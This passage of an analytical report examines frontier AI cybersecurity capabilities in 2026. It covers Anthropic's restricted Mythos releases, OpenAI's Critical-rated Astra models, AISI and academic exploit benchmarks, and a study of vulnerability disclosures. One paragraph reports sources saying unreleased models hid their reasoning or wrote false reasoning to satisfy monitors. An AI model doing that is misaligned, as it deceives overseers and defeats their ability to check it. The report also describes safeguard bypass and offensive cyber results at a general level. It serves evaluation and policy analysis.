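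| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Cybersecurity use only |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more | As before |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Anyone | An older model answers most security requests |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview | Cyber safeguards lifted |
| September | Fable 5.1 | Anyone | May find flaws, but not build exploits |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Vetted US organisations at first | Looser safeguards for approved work |
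| November | Mythos 5.2 | Approved applicants | Depend on the applicant's tier |

A US government order interrupted access to both June models for some weeks. In August, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to more defenders. It also set up a $35 million fund of credits for people helping to secure open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

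The September release changed more than the others. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the public could now use the model to find software flaws, while requests to build exploits or carry out break-in tests would still go to an Opus model. Five months earlier, Anthropic had said it was withholding Mythos because the model was skilled at both finding and exploiting flaws. The change fits what Cheng and colleagues wrote in May, that exploits are the greater worry. It still helps attackers somewhat, because someone who can write exploits unaided may now use a public model to find the flaws. Anthropic presented the change as an improvement for defenders and said its security safeguards now interrupted users about 60% less often.

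On 6 October, Anthropic replaced its hand-picked list with an application scheme. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, all of which include the newer Mythos models.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
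| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | 25 | None |

Members of Project Glasswing moved to the Specialized tier, where Anthropic and the US government review every application together. Applicants for Red Team Access must supply evidence such as a testing accreditation or a recent CVE credit, and must attest that they run background checks. The lowest tier is much easier to enter, since an independent researcher with a paid subscription can apply with a passport and, if asked, a live selfie. In April, such a researcher had no comparable way to get access to the model, except perhaps as a maintainer of open-source software.

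The price also fell. Mythos 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40, about a third of the April price. High running costs may have helped keep the first group of users small, but they are a less plausible reason for restricting later versions.

Anthropic kept its word and never released Mythos Preview to the public, but it made most of the model's abilities available in other forms. It kept the tightest limits on building exploits and attacking critical systems. These limits remained after the attention had passed, whereas people who suspected a publicity stunt would have expected all the limits to disappear. The documents don't show whether Anthropic loosened the others because its safeguards had improved or because competitors were catching up, since both were happening at once.

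### OpenAI's vetted users and its "Critical" rating

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement by releasing models widely and then holding back particular abilities. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Nolan reported that it was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's published system for grading dangerous capabilities.

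OpenAI also began to offer special versions to security professionals. On 30 April, it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a website about software security. The site quoted a TechCrunch headline noting that OpenAI had earlier disparaged Anthropic for limiting Mythos. The three levels of access to GPT-5.5, described earlier, followed the same approach. By June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described leading developers as converging on a strategy of selective access. It noted that this gave AI companies a say in which defenders could use the best tools.

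On 1 September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it would soon release the model broadly, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This went further than Anthropic had in describing the danger. OpenAI said it would initially limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. It then released GPT-6 Astra and, in mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rates Critical.

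In the version of the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical, the next level up, if it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. For Critical models, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

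That definition covers everything Anthropic said about Mythos in April and more. OpenAI still released such a model to the public because it rates a model by what it can do without safeguards, then judges separately whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. Ordinary users get Astra with the safeguards on, while people OpenAI trusts get more of its cyber abilities. So OpenAI was also claiming that release should be restricted, but only for certain abilities instead of the whole model. Anthropic had done the same with Fable 5 in June.

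The case for releasing Astra therefore depends on how well those safeguards hold, which the rating does not measure. A user who got past them would have a tool that OpenAI considers capable of attacking well-defended systems unaided. The UK AI Security Institute has since said its own results support the Critical rating for both Astra models, but it ran those tests with the safeguards off, so the results do not show how well the safeguards work.

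Anthropic and OpenAI drew up their risk categories separately, so the ratings do not show that OpenAI's models are more dangerous than Anthropic's. In September, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber abilities of any model it had released, but placed it in the lower risk category of its own Frontier Compliance Framework. The companies' test scores are also hard to compare. When Anthropic compared Mythos 5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on an attack-planning test in November, it noted that each laboratory had used different tasks.

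### Models that neither company has released

Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use only, others wanted to stop training new ones, and some thought the problem was fixable.

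In April, Anthropic had warned that strangers would misuse Mythos. Mills's sources described a different danger, saying the newest models were themselves difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models apparently hid their reasoning, or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Refusing to sell such a model would keep it away from criminals, but would not stop it from misbehaving on the developer's own computers.

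"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow more time for security. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In the replies Mills reported, neither company confirmed or denied having a model it considered too dangerous to release.

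The article is useful evidence of opinion inside the companies, which official announcements rarely include. Employees who speak anonymously are less likely to be following a marketing plan, though some may want to win an internal argument. The two dozen sources are a small, self-selected group, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them.

An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved for over 150 years. Outsiders can check the proof without using the model. The proof is strong evidence that Anthropic has more capable models than those it sells, but it does not show that they are hard to control.

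### The cryptography statement of December

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose.

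Cryptographic algorithms keep data secret by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The companies said the weaknesses were in the mathematics itself. That makes them harder to fix than the flaws Mythos found in April, which were mostly mistakes in particular programs. A programmer can correct a mistake in OpenBSD with a few lines of code, but if the mathematics behind an algorithm is weak, everyone who uses it may have to switch to another. The companies recommended the post-quantum standards from the US standards agency NIST. Experts designed these standards to withstand future quantum computers, and they use different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses.

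In July, Anthropic had published similar work openly. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk, and it let other people check them. A cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), explained that the HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, so anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was a subtler gain in speed, and checking it took more expert work.

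In December the companies offered nothing comparable. They did not even publish a hash of their methods, which would have let them prove later what they knew and when. Anthropic had done this for its unpatched flaws in April. The companies may have feared that more detail would help an attacker, but without it the public had no direct way to test the claim.

However, officials supported it. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, and the companies later said the warning referred to their discoveries. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms currently in use. He also said it was unrelated to a theoretical attack on next-generation cryptography that Anthropic had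 published that week (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

Whitehouse's confirmation is stronger evidence than a company document, because his agency has no model to sell. But the agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and he did not say whether his staff had reproduced the attack. He also declined to name the algorithms and referred questions about who made the discovery to the National Security Agency.

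He was much less alarming about the harm, saying that he saw no immediate threat, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and thought people generally shouldn't worry about their bank accounts' security. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. His agency kept its existing timetable, under which the most important systems should switch by the end of 2030, though he stressed that the deadlines were not optional. The US agency, by contrast, told operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up the change immediately.

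Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. The earlier date is better evidence of their concern than the wording of the statement, because moving faster takes money and engineers' time, and outsiders will be able to see whether at least their public services have changed. It isn't conclusive, since both companies would have had to switch eventually.

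Secrecy may not protect the older algorithms for long. The companies noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. But if two laboratories separately found serious ones within months of each other, a third with a comparable model could probably do the same.

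## Controlled tests of whether the models could do what was claimed

Anthropic chose which results to publish about Mythos Preview in April, so outsiders needed tests that the company had not designed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) soon provided some. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports how the model did on AISI's own tasks, which AISI had also given to earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

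### AISI's April test of Mythos Preview

AISI started with capture-the-flag tests. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of its expert-level tasks. Mythos succeeded on them 73% of the time. AISI averaged five runs and let the model use up to 50 million tokens in each.

These tasks test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore also used The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

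AISI staff gave Mythos access to the test network and told it to attack. The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms at a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

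Mythos failed on a different range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving as it neared that limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced better scores.

These results confirm a clear improvement over earlier models on tasks that Anthropic did not choose. They provide less support for Anthropic's most striking claim, that Mythos could find flaws experts had missed for decades. AISI's staff had built the weaknesses into their tests, and a planted weakness is easier to find than one in OpenBSD that nobody knew about.

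### GPT-5.5 and the length of Anthropic's lead

Within weeks, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported an average pass rate on expert tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos.

It is unclear why Mythos scored 73% in the first report and 68.6% in this one. AISI may have changed the mix of tasks or run the model again, and either could easily explain the difference. If the four levels of AISI's 95-task suite are about the same size, each has roughly 24 tasks, and each task is worth about 4 percentage points. The drop in Mythos's score then amounts to about one task, and the gap between the two models is smaller still, so their scores are best treated as a tie.

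Results on the cyber range were similar. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos in 3 of 10. Ten attempts per model are far too few to show whether those rates differ. AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

In its leaked March draft, Anthropic had called Mythos "far ahead" of every other model in cyber capabilities. That may have been true of the models then on sale, but on AISI's tests the lead over OpenAI lasted only weeks. The length of the lead matters for the value of the restriction because, in the game Landolt and colleagues analysed, early access helps defenders only while attackers lack a comparable model. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 declined to write working attack code, so its scores do not mean that attackers had such a model. But keeping these capabilities from attackers now depended on OpenAI's safeguards as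 well as Anthropic's list of partners.

In May, Anthropic moved ahead again. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 when AISI tested it. GPT-5.5 had by then completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

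| Model | Expert tasks passed | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 73%, later given as 68.6% | 3 of 10 | Never completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | Never completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | No figure reported | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The gap between six completions and three could be chance, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Even a real difference could come from a small improvement at each step, because a long attack fails if any step fails. A model that gets through each of 32 steps 96% of the time will finish about 27% of its attempts, and one that does so 98% of the time will finish about 52%. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of a lead, since no other model had completed that range. OpenAI was not far behind, though. The Decoder's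 *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* noted that GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version for a small group of vetted defenders, also reached full takeover of The Last Ones in its best attempts.

### Two tests of building exploits

When Anthropic announced Mythos, its researchers were most worried about the model's ability to build exploits, but no public test was hard enough to measure that ability. Academic researchers published two harder tests over the following weeks, and Cheng and colleagues reported the results in May.

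Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 flaws, all since patched, in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that corrects it, and has to build an exploit. Programs then check for 16 abilities, which the researchers group into five levels. At the top level, the model can run any code inside V8, which in a browser is like taking over a whole tab. To reach that level, it has to break through an inner barrier that Google added to contain such flaws.

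Mythos reached the top level on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it under the same conditions. One other model on the public scoreboard had reached it on two flaws, with the help of private software belonging to its developer or tester.

Anthropic ran the tests of its own models, then gave every result and transcript to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. This is better than a company checking its own results. All the models used the same software and had the same 300-turn limit. The scoring programs repeated the final checks under varied conditions so that a model could not pass by copying one value that happened to work.

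A model might still do well on old flaws because it read about them in training, but Lee's comments on one of the 41 make this unlikely to be the full explanation. Publicly known exploits for that flaw worked only some of the time, while the one Mythos wrote worked almost every time. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had once privately discussed the approach Mythos used and dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information about it.

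ExploitGym covers more kinds of software. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions built it from 898 patched flaws in the Linux kernel, the V8 JavaScript engine and many open-source projects. Security researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also contributed. A model has two hours to write an exploit that retrieves a hidden token from the target. An attempt succeeds only if the token is correct and a separate AI model judges that the exploit used the intended flaw.

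| Model | Exploits using the intended flaw | Share of the 898 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 2% |

Anthropic ran the trials of Mythos and Opus. The results for its two models are far apart, while those for Mythos and GPT-5.5 are fairly close, much as they were in AISI's tests. Mythos retrieved the token on another 69 tasks by using a flaw other than the intended one. Those attempts did not count towards its 157, but they suggest that the model could find a different flaw when the suggested one was difficult to exploit.

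Mythos failed on most of the tasks, even though the testers had switched off some standard protections that make exploits harder to build. Cheng and colleagues concluded that Mythos could build complete exploits for the world's most widely used software. The evidence supports that conclusion for some flaws, but does not show that Mythos could build a complete exploit for any flaw an attacker might choose.

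Cheng and colleagues also updated their own test, which uses smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. They chose 12 contracts that thieves had exploited after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have read about the thefts. In simulation, Mythos took $35 million and was the only model to exploit all 12. The next best took about $20 million. Of all these tests, this one came closest to theft from a financial system, but the published comparison covered only Anthropic's models, so it doesn't show whether Mythos outperformed competitors' models.

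### The case that small models could do the same

Sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated how special Mythos was, because cheap models could find the same software flaws. The argument goes back to an experiment by Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. About a week after the Mythos announcement, he showed eight small models with openly published weights the code containing the flaws that Anthropic had featured. According to AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*, all eight detected the best-known one, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an attacker run code on a machine remotely. The smallest model used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost pennies per million tokens.

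*Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published by APNIC, the internet registry for Asia and the Pacific, argues that the valuable part is the system around the model. Such a system, often called a harness, splits a program into pieces, selects what to show the model, and checks the answers. The author built a harness from his own open-source software and reported that ordinary commercial models could then reproduce the kind of discoveries Anthropic had credited to Mythos.

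The main objection is that Fort had told the models where to look. In an online discussion titled *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter compared Anthropic's task to finding a needle in a haystack, and Fort's to telling a needle from a single straw. Commenters also pointed out that the models raised many false alarms. The models flagged the flawed code all 18 times, but they also flagged code without the flaw 12 times out of 18.

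A false-alarm rate like that would make a search of a whole program nearly useless. If a program has 3,000 sections and one serious flaw, a model that wrongly flags two-thirds of the sound sections will produce about 2,000 false alarms alongside the real flaw, and somebody has to check them all. The rate might be lower on ordinary code, because patched code can still look suspicious. Even so, a model that labeled everything "flawed" would also have scored 18 out of 18 on the flawed code.

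AISLE took up this objection in a follow-up, *System Over Model*, which describes an automated scanner that the company tried with six models. It ran the scanner on both flawed and patched code to see whether it would flag only the flawed code. Some small open-weight models did surprisingly well. Fort also found the FreeBSD flaw again using the scanner and one of OpenAI's smallest models, for under $100.

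An outside researcher then tried to repeat the result with even cheaper models. *System Over Model, Tested* (clearbluejar) describes running the scanner with two open-weight models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, on about 50 files, the whole section of FreeBSD that contained the flaw. Both models seemed to miss it at first, but a second run cast doubt on that conclusion. The search was more realistic than Fort's first experiment, though the researcher still knew which part of FreeBSD to search.

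AISLE's best evidence comes from previously unknown flaws. Fort's *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* counts the eight security advisories that FreeBSD published in April 2026. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had found three of the flaws using Claude, and AISLE had found another three with its own system. No one could have used hindsight to point AISLE's system at its three, because they were still unknown. But six flaws in one operating system are a small sample, and the count ignores how serious each one was. An AISLE researcher also worked with the system, so the equal count does not show that a small model could have found the flaws without expert help.

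None of these experiments tested whether a small model could build a working exploit for a flaw it had found. ExploitBench gave each model the flaw and the patch, and tested only what the model could build from them. Every model used the same harness, so the harness cannot explain why Mythos reached the top level on 21 flaws and the others on none. Another model succeeded twice with private software, which suggests that a better harness helps, but not nearly enough to match Mythos.

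Both sides therefore have good evidence for part of their case. A specialist company with a well-designed system could compete with Anthropic at finding flaws, so Anthropic had little or no lead there. Its lead in turning flaws into attacks was large over most models but smaller over GPT-5.5. Anthropic had described both skills together in April, which made its lead sound broader than it was.

The tests cannot show whether there were thousands of serious flaws, a number Anthropic estimated from a checked sample. A model could pass every AISI task and still send software makers many reports of trivial problems. Only the makers' decisions on the remaining reports can show how many were real.

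Fort's experiments weaken the claims that Anthropic was ahead and that restricting access to Mythos would help. They do not reduce the possible harm, and may increase it. If anyone can find serious flaws with a free model and a good harness, attackers can too, and keeping Mythos from the public would do little to stop them.

### The autumn models and AISI's hardest network

By autumn, some of these tests had become too easy for newer models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a version of ExploitBench, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. That score cannot be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 21 out of 41 because the newer version used a different set of flaws. MindFort, which sells security testing, describes the newer set in *How good is GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity* as 20 serious V8 flaws, which models had to exploit in real versions of Chrome.

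When OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, Astra's score fell to 39%. Newer flaws may be harder, and a model is less likely to have read about them in training. The lower figure is the better guide to what an attacker could do with a newly public flaw. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4%. If OpenAI used the same tasks and time limit as in May, that is more than twice Mythos Preview's score.

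On 1 December, AISI reported results from a much harder range called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that this network has stronger security than The Last Ones and that its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

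The network belongs to an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and security software on individual machines (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. Its goal was to take administrator control of the research division's Windows machines, and AISI gave it no other guidance.

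| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These results are unlikely to be due to luck, unlike the 3 out of 10 in April. A model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of solving the range 12 times in a row. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, test them with experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range to last much longer.

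AISI gave several caveats about the result. Its staff had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance. The security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. One built-in Windows protection was off because it worked poorly on the simulated machines, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, which Zorz noted is unusual for a company today.

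A router that AISI had misconfigured also helped the models by letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines at the edge of the network. The test therefore does not show whether they could have broken into those machines. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time, so the mistake cannot fully explain the Astra models' success.

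The security-testing company Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in every simulated network attack and every test of finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged 94% on the attacks and 85% on the tests. But GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI also called its network hardened, and the two results are compatible if Irregular's targets had protections that AISI's network lacked. Companies and testers use "hardened" for quite different levels of security, which is a problem because OpenAI's definition of a Critical model depends on the word.

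Irregular also tested how well the models evade detection and found almost no progress, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. AISI's range hardly tested this skill, because nobody was looking for the intruder. A company with a good security team might therefore be much safer from these models than the perfect score on Zero Energy suggests.

The December test also doesn't show whether OpenAI's models were ahead of other developers' models, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, because AISI had tried only OpenAI's on Zero Energy. AISI said it expected to test others in future. The results do show how quickly a lead can lose its value. In April, AISI could say only that the best available model could attack a weakly defended network, and it succeeded less than a third of the time. Less than eight months later, two models from another company reliably took over a much better defended network.

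### Why a test score is not a measure of harm

The tests leave little doubt about the capability. AISI and academic researchers used different tasks and each found a large improvement with Mythos, and newer models have since done better. Some scores are probably too low. AISI noted in December that a larger budget, a better harness or a person guiding the model could improve the results. Failures are especially weak evidence that a model can't do a task, because Mythos failed on Cooling Tower in April and a newer version completed it a month later.

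Controlled tests are a weaker guide to harm than to capability, because testers fix in advance most of the conditions that determine harm. They choose the target, switch off the safeguards, give the model network access and decide whether there are defenders. Outside the laboratory, all of these vary. Suppose one company's security team usually notices an intruder within ten hours and another's within four. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy would be too slow to succeed at either company, but its fastest would succeed at the first, a difference that a test without defenders can't measure.

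A test also cannot show how many people would want to use the model for an attack, or whether they could get past its safeguards. Clark thought OpenAI had misjudged potential attackers with GPT-2 by imagining them to be as skilled as its own staff. The low cost of the December runs makes the number of attackers more important, since $168 would not stop any serious criminal. But some criminals will lack access to such a model, and others may already have easier methods, such as stolen passwords. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which would be more relevant to deciding whether to release them.

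British officials have acknowledged these limits while treating the results as urgent. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the UK's technology ministry (DSIT) and cybersecurity agency (NCSC), called Mythos and GPT-5.5 a step change but warned that simulated tests give only a limited understanding of real conditions. The government had begun trying frontier models in its own cyber defence. On the day of the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh wrote in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of these models changes the calculation of risk for every organisation. Advice to prepare is reasonable even without a measured level of harm, because better security takes months to put in place and also helps against human attackers. Measuring the harm requires records of real flaws and attacks, such as those Mosk studied.

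## Vulnerabilities and attacks recorded after the restricted release

CVE entries and public catalogues of exploited flaws record what happens after someone discloses a flaw. Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, used these records to study 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026. He wanted to see what changed when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to some firms and not to others.

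### How the comparison works

Disclosures were already rising and public AI tools were improving, so counting flaws before and after April would not isolate the effect of Mythos. Mosk used difference-in-differences, which takes the change at firms that got the model and removes the change at firms that did not. Suppose a firm with the model goes from 30 disclosures a month to 90, while a firm without it goes from 10 to 15. The second firm's disclosures grew by half for reasons unrelated to the model. If the first firm's would have grown at the same rate without the model, they would have reached 45, so the model accounts only for the doubling from 45 to 90.

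The 13 firms with access were the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk compared them with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda, over the six months before the launch and the six months after it. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could have joined Project Glasswing. Many non-Chinese firms might have joined, since Anthropic did not name the 150 or so organisations it admitted in June. The Chinese firms did have other AI tools, including domestic models such as DeepSeek's, so the study measures what Mythos added to such tools.

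The method gives a wrong answer if the two groups would have diverged even without the launch. Mosk found no clear divergence before the partners got early access in March, and the effect disappeared when he tested a false launch date of April 2025. He also checked whether China had started to withhold flaws, which would have exaggerated the American firms' gains. Published flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 a month to 193 after the launch, and more independent researchers received credit for finding them. Mosk could not rule out that the authorities had withheld flaws from every public database.

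### What the firms found and fixed

The firms with Mythos increased their disclosures by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. That is 36 more disclosures per firm each month, on top of an earlier average of 29. The estimate varies a good deal depending on the comparison used.

| Comparison | Estimated rise in disclosures |
|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms, each firm weighted equally (main estimate) | About 120% |
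| Chinese firms, based on the number of flaws | About 210% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name | About 90% |
| Chinese firms, separating out an earlier public Anthropic model | About 63% |
| 26 large firms outside China, up to May 2026 | About 40% |
| Chinese firms, with an imaginary launch in April 2025 | None |

The main estimate gives CrowdStrike, which discloses almost no flaws, the same weight as Google. Weighting firms by the number of flaws they publish gives a higher estimate, because some of the firms that publish the most also had the fastest increases. Microsoft and Google published about two-thirds of the group's total between June and September.

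The 63% figure relates to a different problem. Chinese firms could not use Anthropic's ordinary models either, so Mosk's main comparison may partly reflect Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to the public in February. Separating the two models' effects roughly halves the effect he attributes to Mythos. This probably overcorrects, because the calculation attributes the March increase to Opus, although launch partners were already using Mythos by then.

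The comparison with large firms outside China produces the smallest effect, which is also less statistically certain. It covers only the first two months after the launch, and the biggest increases came later. But the small effect is also consistent with large Western companies finding more flaws with whatever tools they had. Oracle, which was not a launch partner, went from 28 disclosures a month before the launch to more than 700 a month from June to September. Mosk could not tell whether Oracle had gained access to Mythos.

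Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, and disclosures of flaws that an attacker could use remotely without a login roughly doubled. A maker reserves a CVE number when it accepts or confirms a flaw. The median time from that reservation to publication fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were not simply publishing a backlog of old reports.

The clearest sign that Mythos helped comes from the firms' own security teams, who had direct access to it. Before the launch, the average firm published about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found. Afterwards, it published 32. However, outsiders' reports to these firms also rose, from about 18 a month to 54, which is a larger increase in absolute terms. Some of those outsiders may have worked at other firms with Mythos. The rest must have used something else, perhaps public AI models, so Mythos does not account for the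 whole rise.

Finding more flaws could have overwhelmed the people who fix them. Mosk tested this with reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and records when it tells the product's maker and when a fix appears. Firms with Mythos became no slower at fixing flaws, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Distributors of the Linux operating system also passed on fixes as quickly as before, with a median of one day. But these measures cover only flaws that makers eventually fixed and disclosed, so they leave out any backlog of flaws that firms had found but not yet fixed, which may be long.

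Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had received credit for at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had specialised entirely in the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than one who had not worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. These specialists were as likely as before to report a flaw in a given month. They seem to have moved away from software whose owners now had a powerful search tool, a shift that would spread some of the benefit to firms without one.

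The percentages make the drop look larger than it was. The 981 researchers who had done most of their work on the partners' code each reported about one fewer flaw every two years, and their reports on that code were already declining slowly before the launch. Researchers with no credited reports in 2024 more than made up for the partners' loss.

### Why attackers used a smaller share of the flaws

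Mosk found no evidence that doubling disclosures led to more attacks, even though disclosures also tell attackers where to look. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the 26 large firms outside China.

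Both results can be true. Suppose a group of firms publishes 1,000 flaws and attackers use 14 of them, or 1.4%. With a better search tool, the firms publish 2,800 flaws, and attackers still use 14. The share falls by 0.9 points to 0.5%, but customers face as many exploited flaws as before. If the additional 1,800 had been as useful to attackers as the first 1,000, attackers would have exploited about 25 more, so it is good news that they did not. Showing that the tool had prevented attacks would require the number of exploited flaws to fall below the original 14.

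Some of this dilution is automatic. Makers often learn about a zero-day because somebody has caught an attacker using it, so it counts as exploited from the day they disclose it. A flaw that a model finds by reading code starts with no known attack. Adding thousands of such flaws lowers the exploited share even if Mythos never finds one before an attacker does.

Mosk called the fall in the share suggestive, not established. Compared with the Chinese firms, the fall was statistically clear within one month but not within three, and the pattern reversed in the comparison with large firms outside China. The numbers are small. In the period he used for the main comparison, attackers exploited 59 of the partners' flaws within three months, but only eight of the Chinese firms'. Attacks on Chinese routers and cameras also take longer to come to light, a median of 175 days after publication compared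 with the same day for the partners, so Mosk turned to other firms for the count. Even with those firms, the data can rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate rise or fall.

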